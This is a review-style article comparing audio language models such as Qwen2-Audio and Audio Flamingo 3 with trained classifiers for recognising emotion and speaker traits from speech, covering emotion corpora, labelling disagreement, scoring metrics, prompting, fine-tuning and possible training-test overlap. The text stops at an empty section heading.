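# Inferring emotion and speaker traits from speech: audio language models and specialised classifiers compared

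## What a voice carries and how machines read it

A recording of speech contains the speaker's words and signs of their mood, age, sex, regional origin and health. Anything a voice conveys beyond the words is called a paralinguistic attribute, and the field of computational paralinguistics builds software to estimate these attributes from sound. Its best-known branch, speech emotion recognition, has grown steadily since the early 2000s, and its intended uses include voice assistants and call-centre monitoring.

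Two kinds of system now do this work. A trained classifier is a network trained on labelled recordings to choose among a fixed set of labels, such as eight emotions. An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound as input and answers questions about it in text, so one model can name an emotion, estimate an age or summarise the conversation. Papers also call these models speech LLMs, ALMs or LALMs. Comparing the two kinds of system requires some care about what counts as a correct answer, because no instrument can establish what a speaker feels.

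### Traits, states and their acoustic traces

Paralinguistic attributes differ in how long they last. Ren, Pistrosch and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Silent Paralinguistics*, sort them into long-term traits such as age, sex and personality, short-term states such as emotion, and conditions in between, such as sleepiness. Accent is also a long-term trait. Health conditions can be short-term, like a cold, or long-term, like many neurological diseases. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of software that grades synthetic speech, similarly separates vocal qualities that are stable for a given speaker from those that change with the content and the situation.

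Anatomy explains much of what is stable in a voice. *Rethinking the frequency code* summarises the source-filter account of speech, in which the vocal folds in the larynx produce a wave (the source) and the vocal tract above them reshapes it (the filter). Listeners perceive the folds' rate of vibration, the fundamental frequency, as pitch. The resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, determine which vowel a listener hears and much of the voice's timbre. Vocal folds average 16 mm long in men and 10 mm in women, and vocal tracts average 18 cm in men and 15 cm in women. As a result, men speak at about 120 Hz and women at about 200 Hz. According to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, pitch and formants together account for 98.8% of the perceived difference between male and female voices.

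Sex is therefore easy to estimate from sound. Other bodily traits are much harder. *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation* notes that neither pitch nor formants explain a substantial part of the variation in body size among speakers of the same sex, so there is little acoustic evidence for estimating weight from the voice.

Temporary states also alter pitch and formants, along with loudness, speaking rate and voice quality. Two common measures of voice quality are jitter, the small variations in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the equivalent variations in loudness. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of healthy adults who were not acting. Anger was associated with higher pitch, greater volume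 and faster speech, and stress with higher pitch and intensity. The review found no consistent pattern for fear or anxiety. The studies met on average 65% of the review's quality criteria, so even the evidence for anger is moderately strong at best.

The effect of emotion is easier to isolate when the words stay the same. In *AlbEmo* (Loka, Lili and colleagues, 2026), ten Albanian speakers said six neutral sentences, such as the Albanian for "The car is in the garage", in seven emotional styles. The table gives averages over the 60 clips of each style, with loudness relative to the same speaker's neutral voice.

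| Style | Duration (s) | Mean pitch (Hz) | Loudness against neutral (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.54 | 157 | 0 |
| Happiness | 2.91 | 221 | +5.9 |
| Sadness | 3.74 | 154 | −3.3 |
| Anger | 2.96 | 197 | +8.8 |
| Fear | 2.81 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Surprise | 3.09 | 202 | +4.0 |
| Disgust | 3.02 | 156 | +0.6 |

No single measurement separates the seven styles. Happiness and fear have almost the same pitch but differ by five decibels in loudness. Disgust has the same pitch as neutral speech and nearly the same loudness, and human listeners recognised it least often.

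Traits and states are also hard to separate because they affect the same acoustic features. In these recordings, anger raised average pitch by a quarter, but women's voices are typically two thirds higher than men's, so a pitch of 200 Hz may come from a calm woman or an agitated man. To correct for this, Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, compared each actor with that actor's own neutral voice. A system given only one short clip of an unfamiliar speaker cannot make this comparison. Even with the correction, actors differed considerably in how they expressed emotion. At normal intensity, factors common to all the actors (chiefly the emotion itself) explained 51% of the variation in average loudness, and including each actor's individual way of expressing each emotion raised the figure to 85%.

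### Where emotion labels come from

In speaker identification, every recording has a settled correct answer. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2025) notes that emotion has no such answer. The makers of a corpus (a collection of recordings with labels) must get emotion labels from people. They can use the emotion they asked the speaker to portray, which gives an expressed label, or ask listeners which emotion they heard, which gives a perceived label.

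Listeners often hear a different style from the one the speaker intended. Loka and colleagues played their clips to native listeners, who chose among the seven styles without seeing which was intended. Of 1,260 judgements, 73% matched the intention, compared with 14% expected from guessing. The rate ranged from 84% for surprise to 41% for disgust. The conditions favoured agreement, because the team had selected speakers whose trial recordings sounded clear, and three of the four listeners were also speakers in the corpus and may have known some of the voices.

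Corpora also differ in the kind of speech they hold. In acted speech, performers portray a requested emotion; natural speech comes from recordings that people made for other purposes, such as podcasts. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, argue that actors given set sentences tend to produce exaggerated or stereotyped emotion. Unlike natural speech, however, set sentences prevent a system from guessing the emotion from the words. Of the 35 corpora that Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) catalogue in *VoxEmo*, a benchmark for audio language models, 28 are acted and mostly carry expressed labels, while the seven natural ones all carry perceived labels. A system's higher score on acted speech may therefore be due to the speech, the labels or both.

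Five English corpora recur throughout this literature.

| Corpus | Speech | Speakers | Clips | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | Acted, two fixed sentences | 24 | 1,440 | 8 emotions, expressed |
| CREMA-D | Acted, fixed sentences | 91 | 7,442 | 6 emotions, expressed and perceived |
| IEMOCAP | Acted dialogue | 10 | 10,039 | 10 categories, of which tests often use 4; expressed and perceived |
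| MELD | Television dialogue | 407 | 13,703 | 7 emotions, perceived |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural, podcasts | over 3,641 | 267,905 | 8 emotions, perceived |

RAVDESS is the most tightly controlled of them. Every actor says "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" twice in each of eight tones, and at two strengths for every tone except neutral. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) reports ten ratings for each of the 7,356 recordings in the full collection, which also includes song and video. In CREMA-D, at least six people judged every clip. The IEMOCAP actors performed scripted and improvised scenes in pairs, mostly about romantic relationships. Raters saw and heard these clips, so some labels may reflect facial expressions that audio systems don't receive.

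Busso and colleagues list MELD as acted, while Zhang and colleagues list it as natural. Both labels are defensible, since its speakers are actors who were performing for a television audience rather than portraying requested emotions for a corpus.

MSP-Podcast is the largest of the five, with 409 hours of natural speech in clips of roughly 3 to 11 seconds. Its mix of emotions differs somewhat from that of everyday talk because software picked out passages likely to be emotional before people labelled them. Under 30% of all clips are neutral, compared with about 46% in Test 2, a portion that the team assembled without this selection.

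At least five people labelled each MSP-Podcast clip, and they frequently disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all raters agree, is 0.41 for the choice of emotion. Corpus makers usually reduce the votes to one label, choosing either the emotion with more than half the votes (the majority rule) or the one with the most votes (the plurality rule). Chou cites an IEMOCAP clip that received two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. Because frustration and anger tie, the clip fails both rules, and researchers normally drop such clips from the test. By Chou's count, the majority rule discards 45% of the clips in an earlier version of MSP-Podcast, and the plurality rule discards 20%. In the final version, 48,180 clips, or 18%, have no plurality label.

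Those missing clips tend to be the ambiguous ones, so tests that leave them out are easier than real use. Researchers can instead keep the whole spread of votes as the label. If one of five listeners votes for neutral, two for angry, two for sad and none for happy, the label becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures the spread as normalised entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for votes divided evenly among all categories. It exceeds 0.6 for 20% of the training clips in MSP-Podcast and for 34% of those in Test 2, which were not selected for strong emotion.

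Chou argues that systems should learn from disagreement among listeners, though some of that disagreement is error. In 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed that bots seemed to be taking their online labelling tasks, and that some batches had every clip marked "happy". They removed 430 workers and about 45,000 annotations and moved the work to trained students. A good part of the disagreement that remained probably reflects real differences in what people hear.

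Many researchers describe emotion on scales rather than in categories: arousal runs from calm to active, valence from negative to positive, and dominance from weak to strong. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) uses MSP-Podcast and a sister corpus in Taiwanese Mandarin, in which listeners rate each clip from 1 to 7 and the average becomes the label. Scales capture differences that categories hide, such as the difference between cold and hot anger. Chou still prefers categories, arguing that people from different cultures perceive them more consistently.

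A test score measures how well a system's answers agree with the test's labels. A perfect score on RAVDESS would mean that the system always identified the emotion the actor was told to express, while on MSP-Podcast it would mean that the system always picked the emotion most listeners picked. Neither score would show what the speaker felt, which no one recorded. Age and sex are different because documents or the speakers themselves can usually confirm them.

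### How each system arrives at an answer

Both kinds of system start with a speech encoder, a network that turns a recording into vectors (lists of numbers) that other networks can use. Three encoders are common. WavLM was trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech; the version Busso and colleagues use has 24 layers and about 310 million parameters. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser, and its encoder was trained for transcription. emotion2vec is specialised for emotion, and researchers often use its larger successor, emotion2vec+, as a ready-made classifier.

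An encoder built for transcription keeps much of the speaker's tone of voice, even though the words are the same whoever says them and in whatever mood. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández et al., 2026) reports that an emotion recogniser built on frozen encoders, meaning encoders whose parameters were left unchanged, performed slightly better with the transcription encoder Whisper than with WavLM.

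A trained classifier handles a five-second clip as follows. At the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second the clip consists of 80,000 numbers. The encoder converts them into a sequence of vectors, each covering a small fraction of a second. Pooling then merges the sequence into a single vector for the whole clip, in the simplest case by averaging over time; more elaborate versions learn to give some moments more weight. A small output layer computes one score s for each label. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them:

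p(j) = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The label with the highest probability is the answer. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the probabilities closer to the labels, which may be single emotions or the distribution of listeners' votes. The label set is then fixed, so to add "frustrated", the developer has to train a new output layer on examples of frustration.

The output layer can be very simple because the encoder has already extracted most of the information needed. Loka and colleagues used no output layer at all. They averaged WavLM's vectors over each clip, computed the mean vector for each emotion, and labelled each clip with the emotion whose mean was nearest. In a test with six emotions, this method labelled 78% of clips correctly when the means came from the same speaker's other recordings, but only 51% when they were pooled over all ten speakers. The drop illustrates how strongly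 differences between people mask differences between emotions.

An audio language model treats the same clip differently. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, a study of privacy in these models, set out the usual design. A window slides over the waveform and extracts acoustic features at each position. For T samples, a window of N_w samples and a step of N_h samples, the number of positions is

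L = ⌊(T − N_w) / N_h⌋ + 1

With the common settings of a 25-millisecond window and a 10-millisecond step, the five-second clip yields 498 window positions. The encoder turns these into vectors, often fewer than 498. A projection then maps the vectors into the language model's input space, where every word or piece of a word already has a vector of the same length. The model receives the sound followed by the text question as one sequence and generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it.

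Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which anyone can download, both combine the Whisper encoder with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. A classifier built on Whisper uses the same encoder but adds a small layer trained on labels for one task, whereas the audio language models add a large network trained mostly on text. Because the encoder passes on the words as well as the tone, the language model may answer from the words alone. Researchers check for this with a transcript-only control, which gives the model the words without the sound.

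Researchers also have to convert a model's free text into a label before they can score it. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to end with one label from a list, and they count an answer that matches no label as wrong. Bellver-Soler and colleagues present the emotions as lettered options and read the probability that the model assigns to each letter, which gives a probability for every emotion without generating any text. Both the method and the wording of the question can change a model's score.

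Zero-shot use means that the tester puts the question in the prompt and does not train the released model on the test corpus. The model may still have been trained on those recordings before its release. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data include IEMOCAP and MELD, and Qwen2-Audio's training data are undisclosed.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on labelled examples. Busso and colleagues fine-tuned WavLM in this way, with a two-layer head for eight emotions. For a model with billions of parameters, full fine-tuning is expensive, and researchers often use LoRA, a cheap form that leaves the original parameters alone and trains only small added matrices. Where the model has a large matrix W, LoRA uses

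W + (α/r)BA

in which A and B are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Zhang and colleagues used this rank on some of the matrices in the language model and thereby trained fewer than 0.15% of all parameters. Low cost matters for the question of who can adapt such a model to a purpose of their own.

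### How researchers score the answers

Accuracy, which many emotion papers call weighted accuracy, is the share of clips for which the system's answer matches the label. It can mislead when most clips have the same label. If 80 of 100 clips are neutral, 10 are angry and 10 are sad, a system that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 80% but misses every angry and sad clip.

Unweighted accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers within each emotion. Here the shares are 100%, 0% and 0%, which gives 33%. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, also penalises false alarms. For each emotion, precision is the share of clips given that label that actually belong to it, recall is the share of that emotion's clips that the system labels correctly, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For neutral, precision is 0.80 and recall is 1,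 so F1 is 0.89. F1 is 0 for both angry and sad, so macro-F1 is about 0.30.

Another system might correctly label 60 of the neutral clips, 6 of the angry and 6 of the sad. It labels 10 neutral clips as angry and 10 as sad, and the remaining angry and sad clips as neutral. Its accuracy is 72%, lower than that of the system that always gives the same answer, but its unweighted accuracy is 65% and its macro-F1 is 0.58.

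The same thing happens with real data. In Test 1, the main test portion of MSP-Podcast, 36,769 clips are labelled with one of the eight emotions, and 12,457 of these are neutral. Always answering "neutral" would give an accuracy of 34% and a macro-F1 of 0.06. The WavLM classifier of Busso and colleagues reached 39% and 0.297. Its accuracy is barely higher than that of the constant answer, but its macro-F1 is more than four times as high. A macro-F1 of 0.30 is therefore a respectable result with the eight emotions here, though it was worthless in the example with three.

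Log loss scores the probabilities instead of the final choice. For each clip, one multiplies each emotion's share of the votes by the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave it, adds up the products, and then averages over all clips. Lower is better. For the earlier clip with vote shares of 0.2 for neutral, 0.4 for angry and 0.4 for sad, a system that returns exactly these probabilities has a loss of 1.05, the lowest possible. Equal probabilities for all four emotions give 1.39. A system that puts 0.97 on angry and 0.01 on each of the others gets 2.78, although angry is one of the two most common votes, because log loss penalises overconfidence heavily. On MSP-Podcast, Bellver-Soler and colleagues report a log loss of 1.863 for a constant answer that repeats how common each emotion is overall. Any system with a higher loss describes the listeners' votes less well than this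 answer, which ignores the audio.

### Inference as an attack

An attribute inference attack uses data that a person has disclosed, here a recording, to infer private facts that the person has not disclosed. The attacker needs only a recording and a system that returns an estimate, with no access to the speaker's files or devices. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier work on voices, this system was typically a classifier trained for each task.

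## General models against trained classifiers on 35 emotion corpora

VoxEmo, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, compares general models with trained classifiers on 35 corpora in 15 languages. The corpora range from 400 clips of Urdu talk shows to 212,801 podcast clips from MSP-Podcast. Zero-shot, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 both scored below the trained classifier on all 30 corpora with a reference score. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio outscored the classifier on 10 of those corpora, and Audio Flamingo 3 on none.

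### Where the reference scores come from

The reference scores come from an older benchmark. *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained emotion classifiers on top of ten speech encoders, using 32 corpora in 14 languages. It also specifies which clips are for training and which are for testing, and Zhang and colleagues use the same splits. For most corpora with more than six speakers, *EmoBox* divides the speakers into four groups. Each group serves once as the test set while the classifier trains on the other three, so the test voices are always new to it. Corpora with fewer than four speakers can't be divided this way, so a random quarter of the clips serves as the test set, and the classifier is tested on voices it was trained on.

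Even when the test speakers are new to it, the classifier has an advantage over a zero-shot model because its training clips come from the same corpus as the test clips, often with the same sentences, recording conditions and labelling scheme. A user who wants to analyse another kind of recording would have to collect and label examples to get the same benefit.

The reference score for a corpus is the best result among the ten encoders, usually from the large version of Whisper or WavLM. The zero-shot scores likewise come from the best of five prompts. Both selections use the test results, so the classifiers and language models all look slightly better than they would in practice. Some of the comparisons are also inexact. For EmoDB, a German acted corpus, the classifier's score comes from a release with 535 clips, while the language models' scores come from a later release with 816.

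Five of the 35 corpora have no reference score. MSP-Podcast lacks one because Ma and colleagues used an older release with 73,042 clips. Two other large corpora of natural speech, in Mandarin and Taiwanese Mandarin, also lack one. Of the remaining 30 corpora, 26 are acted, so the overall result is mainly about acted speech.

### Zero-shot scores

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. AESDD is a Greek corpus of 604 acted clips with five emotions.

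| Corpus | Best zero-shot score | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | Audio Flamingo 3, fine-tuned | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 66.2 (Qwen2-Audio) | 91.1 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| IEMOCAP | 64.0 (Audio Flamingo 3) | 82.4 | 65.2 | 73.1 |
| AESDD | 38.6 (Qwen2-Audio) | 40.1 | 29.7 | 84.2 |
| MELD | 29.8 (Audio Flamingo 3) | 39.3 | 25.7 | 33.0 |
| MSP-Podcast, Test 1 | 28.7 (Audio Flamingo 3) | 29.2 | 19.1 | no reference |

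Across the 30 corpora, the median gap between the best zero-shot score and the trained classifier's score is 34 points. The gap is narrowest on MELD (3 points), RAVDESS (8), IEMOCAP (9) and CREMA-D (10), all in English. It is widest on MEAD, an English acted corpus with eight emotions, where Qwen2-Audio scored 13 and the classifier scored 81.

The comparison would have been closer on some corpora with a weaker classifier. Qwen2-Audio scored 66.2 on CREMA-D, higher than four of the ten classifiers that Ma and colleagues trained, including the one built on the wav2vec 2.0 encoder (61.8). On IEMOCAP, Audio Flamingo 3 outscored seven of the ten. On AESDD, however, even the weakest classifier scored 44.7, higher than both language models.

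The gap is often smaller on natural speech, largely because the classifiers also do badly on it. On MSP-Podcast, Audio Flamingo 3 scores 28.7, and the WavLM classifier that Busso and colleagues trained on that corpus scores 29.7. On Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts, Zhang and colleagues combined Qwen2-Audio's answers to several prompts and got 31.1, between two trained systems at 28.3 and 35.5. On the Urdu talk shows, however, the classifier scores 88 and the better language model scores 37.

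### How the prompt moves the score

Zhang and colleagues tried five prompts. The direct prompt asks for the emotion immediately. Another asks the model to transcribe the speech before answering, and a third asks it to first describe the pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and voice quality. A fourth asks for both the transcript and the description, and the longest also asks the model to explain how they support its answer. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause any of the differences between prompts.

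On TESS, another English acted corpus, Qwen2-Audio scored 73.9 when it described the voice first and 24.9 when it also wrote a transcript, a spread of 49 points. The spread exceeded 20 points on 11 of the 35 corpora.

Asking for a transcript lowered Qwen2-Audio's score on 22 of the 28 acted corpora and Audio Flamingo 3's on 25. On CREMA-D, Qwen2-Audio fell from 66.2 to 19.5. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the sentences are fixed, the transcript holds no information about the right label. It can still mislead the model, because the transcript it has just written becomes part of the input for the label. A neutral sentence may then bias the model towards answering "neutral", whatever the voice sounds like.

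eNTERFACE is a strong exception among the acted corpora, as the transcript prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 40 to 60. The benchmark lists this corpus as spontaneous rather than scripted, and a transcript should help wherever the words vary with the emotion. The prompt also helped Qwen2-Audio on six of the seven natural corpora, including MSP-Podcast, where its score rose from 12.3 to 20.4. This fits Bellver-Soler and colleagues' finding that audio language models rely mostly on the words when the words carry emotion. However, Audio Flamingo 3 did worse with a transcript on all seven natural corpora, including the English ones.

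The acoustic description was Qwen2-Audio's best prompt on 18 corpora, 16 of them acted. It places statements about the voice just before the label, which is useful when the words are fixed. It was the best prompt on 13 of the 18 acted corpora in non-English or mixed languages, compared with 3 of the 10 in English, possibly because the model understands less of what speakers say in other languages, while terms such as "loud" and "fast" apply to speech in any language.

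The description lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score on 28 of the 35 corpora, so it does not help every model. Audio Flamingo 3 did best with the direct prompt on 25 corpora. Asking for both a transcript and a description was never the best choice for either model, and adding an explanation was best in only 4 of the 70 combinations of model and corpus. Someone with unlabelled recordings cannot measure which prompt works best on them, so the best-prompt scores are an upper estimate of what that person would get.

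Results for one model can differ even more between research groups. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Ambiguous Emotions with Test-Time Scaling in Audio-Language Models*, asked Qwen2-Audio for the probability of each emotion in IEMOCAP clips and took the most probable one as its answer. They report an F1 score of 0.21. Zhang and colleagues also asked for probabilities, but worded the request differently and got a macro-F1 of 0.63 on the same four emotions. The two teams selected different clips, 4,373 in one case and 5,531 in the other, but this seems unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

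### Combining several answers

Test-time scaling means using more computation for each answer without retraining the model. Jia and colleagues tested five such methods on Qwen2-Audio. One prompts the model to reason step by step. The other four generate several candidate answers, each giving a probability for every emotion, and then choose among them or average them.

The simplest average uses the model's own confidence. If candidate b has log-likelihood α_b (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that piece of text) and predicts the distribution p_b, the combined answer is

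p = Σ_b w_b p_b, with w_b = exp(α_b) / Σ_j exp(α_j)

If two candidates have log-likelihoods of −1.0 and −1.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. If the first puts 0.8 on anger and the second 0.3, the combined answer puts 0.61 on anger. Jia and colleagues used five candidates in this version. In another, GPT-4o receives the clip and scores three candidates, and its scores supply the weights.

The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted distribution and the distribution of listeners' votes. It is 0 when the two are equal and rises towards 1 as they differ more.

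| Method, with Qwen2-Audio | IEMOCAP | MSP-Podcast | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.359 | 0.413 | 0.317 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.358 | 0.439 | 0.331 |
| Most probable of five answers | 0.345 | 0.460 | 0.332 |
| Weighted average of five answers | 0.336 | 0.396 | 0.291 |
| Average of three, weighted by GPT-4o | 0.343 | 0.285 | 0.297 |

Averaging with the model's own weights reduced the divergence on all three corpora, by 4% to 8%. Picking the single most probable candidate increased it on two, probably because one candidate rarely covers the range of what listeners heard. Step-by-step reasoning worked best on the CREMA-D clips that divided listeners most and less well on the clear ones.

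The 31% drop that GPT-4o's weights produced on MSP-Podcast is hard to interpret because a second measure of overlap between the same distributions, which normally moves with the first, barely changed (0.611, against 0.612 for the single answer). Averaging five answers raised F1 for choosing the right emotion from 0.21 to 0.37 on IEMOCAP, but only from 0.21 to 0.24 on MSP-Podcast, and F1 on CREMA-D hardly changed.

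### Repeated prompts and fusion with specialists

Another approach is to give a trained classifier the general model's emotion scores as extra input. Kataria and Hu (2026), in *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models*, do this with a method called ZS-Fuse. Their general models compute similarity scores instead of generating text. One encoder turns the clip into a vector, a second does the same for phrases such as "angry speech", and the similarity between the vectors is the score for that emotion. ZS-Fuse appends these scores to the vector from a specialist encoder such as WavLM, and an output layer trained on labels predicts the emotion.

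They paired each of three general models with four specialist encoders and tested the pairs on three corpora. CLSP, the general model trained on detailed descriptions of speech, improved the result in 9 of 12 combinations, while the other two improved it in 5 and 3. The gains were small. With the large WavLM, CLSP raised unweighted accuracy from 84.4% to 87.1% on a four-emotion version of RAVDESS and from 70.5% to 71.1% on IEMOCAP, but lowered it slightly on MSP-Podcast. The RAVDESS test set has only 112 clips, and results varied between repeated training runs by more than the gain.

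Kataria and Hu also repeated the prompts, playing the clip one to four times in a row and changing the text to, for example, "3 instances of angry speech", for 16 combinations in all. With WavLM and CLSP, scores on RAVDESS ranged from 80.1% to 89.8% across the combinations, compared with 84.4% for WavLM alone. They found no clear trend that would let a user choose the number of repeats in advance. Picking the best of 16 results on such a small test set inflates the score, so the 89.8% is weak evidence that repetition helps.

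CLSP reached 74.2% on RAVDESS at its best setting, without any emotion training on that corpus. A fine-tuned classifier built on a smaller WavLM reached 69.5%, and the other three classifiers reached at least 81%. Zero-shot systems can therefore beat a weaker trained classifier on easy material, as Qwen2-Audio did on CREMA-D.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning lets the language model train, as the classifier did, on labelled clips from the corpus it is tested on. After fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen2-Audio beat the score from its best zero-shot prompt in 34 of 36 tests (MSP-Podcast counts twice because it has two test portions). The mean gain was 23.7 points. The fine-tuned model outscored the trained classifier on 10 of the 30 comparable corpora and came within 3 points on another 5. Two of the ten wins are by less than half a point, but the margins on CREMA-D and RAVDESS are 14.5 and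 12.6 points.

The classifier made far better use of a few hundred labelled clips than Qwen2-Audio did. Fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio beat the classifier on 7 of the 11 corpora with at least 5,000 clips, but on none of the 9 with fewer than 1,000. On AESDD, fine-tuning improved Qwen2-Audio by only 1.5 points and left it 44 points behind the classifier.

Longer training might have closed some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues made ten passes over the training clips of every corpus, which amounts to only about 250 parameter updates on AESDD, compared with almost 2,800 on CREMA-D.

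The same schedule helped Audio Flamingo 3 much less. It gained 10.3 points on average, but got worse in 10 of the 36 tests and lost 23 points on EmoDB. It came closest to a trained classifier on CREMA-D, where it scored 1.4 points lower. Zhang and colleagues caution that they tried only one LoRA configuration and that other settings may work better for this model.

Fine-tuning on one corpus can also help on others. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on four English corpora after fine-tuning on each of them.

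| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

In 11 of the 12 cases where the training and test corpora differ, fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio beat its own best zero-shot prompt. The exception is training on IEMOCAP and testing on MELD, which has three emotions that the IEMOCAP training set lacks. Training on MELD's television dialogue even gave a better result on podcasts than training on podcasts. Fine-tuning thus seems to teach the model more than a particular corpus. It may also teach it to give a usable label at all, using information about the voice that zero-shot prompts fail to bring out. Users of Qwen2-Audio may therefore not need labelled recordings of the target kind. This may not hold for other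 models, since fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 beat its zero-shot score in only 3 of the 12 cases.

### Matching the spread of human votes

Zhang and colleagues argue that single labels understate what the language models can do. They say conventional classifiers discard disagreement among listeners, while zero-shot models "uniquely align with human subjective distributions". They tested this on the five corpora that publish individual votes, asking the model to give a probability for each emotion. When its answer did not follow the required format, the scoring software assigned equal probabilities to all emotions. In another method, which they call an ensemble, the model chose one label under each of the five prompts, and the five choices counted as votes.

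One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the listeners' vote shares y and the model's probabilities p:

TV(y, p) = ½ Σ_k |y_k − p_k|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL(y, p) = Σ_k y_k ln(y_k / p_k)

and severely penalises a model that gives almost no probability to an emotion some listeners heard. Take the clip from earlier with vote shares of 0.2 for neutral, 0.4 for angry, 0.4 for sad and 0 for happy. Equal probabilities for all four emotions have a total variation distance of 0.3. A model that is certain the speaker is angry has a distance of 0.6, although it has named one of the two most common votes. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless the software replaces the zeros with small numbers.

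Assigning equal probability to every emotion can therefore look like a good match to human disagreement, and Qwen2-Audio's results include an unintended example. When the model had to describe the voice before giving probabilities, 93.2% of its answers across the five corpora were unreadable and were replaced with equal probabilities, which produced nearly all its scores. The figures below are for Test 1 of MSP-Podcast.

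| Qwen2-Audio's method | Macro-F1 | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 24.4 | 0.715 | 10.37 |
| Description first, mostly unreadable | 1.8 | 0.692 | 1.74 |
| Votes from five prompts | 33.8 | 0.602 | 9.96 |

The unreadable answers were closer to the listeners' votes than the readable ones by both distance measures, but their macro-F1 was close to zero. Assigning equal probability to all eight emotions gives a divergence of at most ln 8, or 2.08, so the direct prompt's 10.37 is a sign of severe overconfidence. The ensemble lowers the total variation distance to 0.602, but most of the predicted probability would still have to move to match the votes. Audio Flamingo 3's ensemble did about as well, at 0.587.

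The results on CREMA-D support the claim more strongly. The ensemble reduced Qwen2-Audio's distance from 0.443 to 0.389, so combining prompts recovers some of the variation in what listeners hear. This agrees with the gains Jia and colleagues got from averaging.

Their results also show that a model can have a good distributional score but classify emotions poorly. On CREMA-D, GPT-4o came closest to the distribution of listeners' votes, with the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence of the eight models they tested, yet its accuracy was 54% and its F1 only 0.12. They attribute the low F1 to its failure to recognise disgust, but a system that missed only disgust could still reach 0.83. If one label covers 54% of the clips, a system that always gives that label also has an accuracy of 54% and a macro-F1 of 0.12. GPT-4o therefore probably gave the most common emotion nearly every time.

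The experiment does not support the word "uniquely", because Zhang and colleagues did not include a trained classifier when they compared distributions. Classifiers can also preserve disagreement between listeners. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* keeps all nine of MSP-Podcast's answer categories and merges each listener's main choice with any secondary emotions to form the target distribution. Bellver-Soler and colleagues also trained their small network on the listeners' votes, and they describe the probabilities of audio language models as poorly calibrated.

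### Two models and their training data

Qwen2-Audio (2024) and Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) are both small models built on the same encoder, but they responded in opposite ways to the acoustic description and very differently to fine-tuning. Results for one are therefore a poor guide to the other, let alone to larger models. In tests by Jia and colleagues, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.37 on podcast clips and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.46 on IEMOCAP, while Qwen2-Audio reached 0.21 on both. Their example prompt included the words of the clip, which may have favoured models with stronger language skills, but part of the deficit in the 35-corpus benchmark is still probably specific to small models.

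Overlap between training and test data, by contrast, favours the general models. MELD and IEMOCAP, both part of Audio Flamingo 3's training data, are two of the three corpora on which the zero-shot models came closest to the classifier. Qwen2-Audio, whose training data are undisclosed, scored 68 on RAVDESS but 13 on MEAD. Both are English acted corpora with eight emotions, and trained classifiers score slightly higher on MEAD (81, against 75 on RAVDESS). Exposure to RAVDESS during training would explain Qwen2-Audio's results, as might differences in the label names or the recordings.

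Qwen2-Audio may also have trained on CREMA-D. After fine-tuning on MELD, it scored 86.6 on CREMA-D, ten points above the best classifier trained on CREMA-D itself. The other explanation is that fine-tuning on television dialogue transfers unusually well to actors reading fixed sentences. Overlap between training and test data can only have raised the language models' scores, so it strengthens the finding that they trail the classifiers zero-shot, but it weakens the evidence from fine-tuning because some of Qwen2-Audio's widest wins are on long-established public corpora that may well have been in its training data.

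## A comparison on the same podcast recordings

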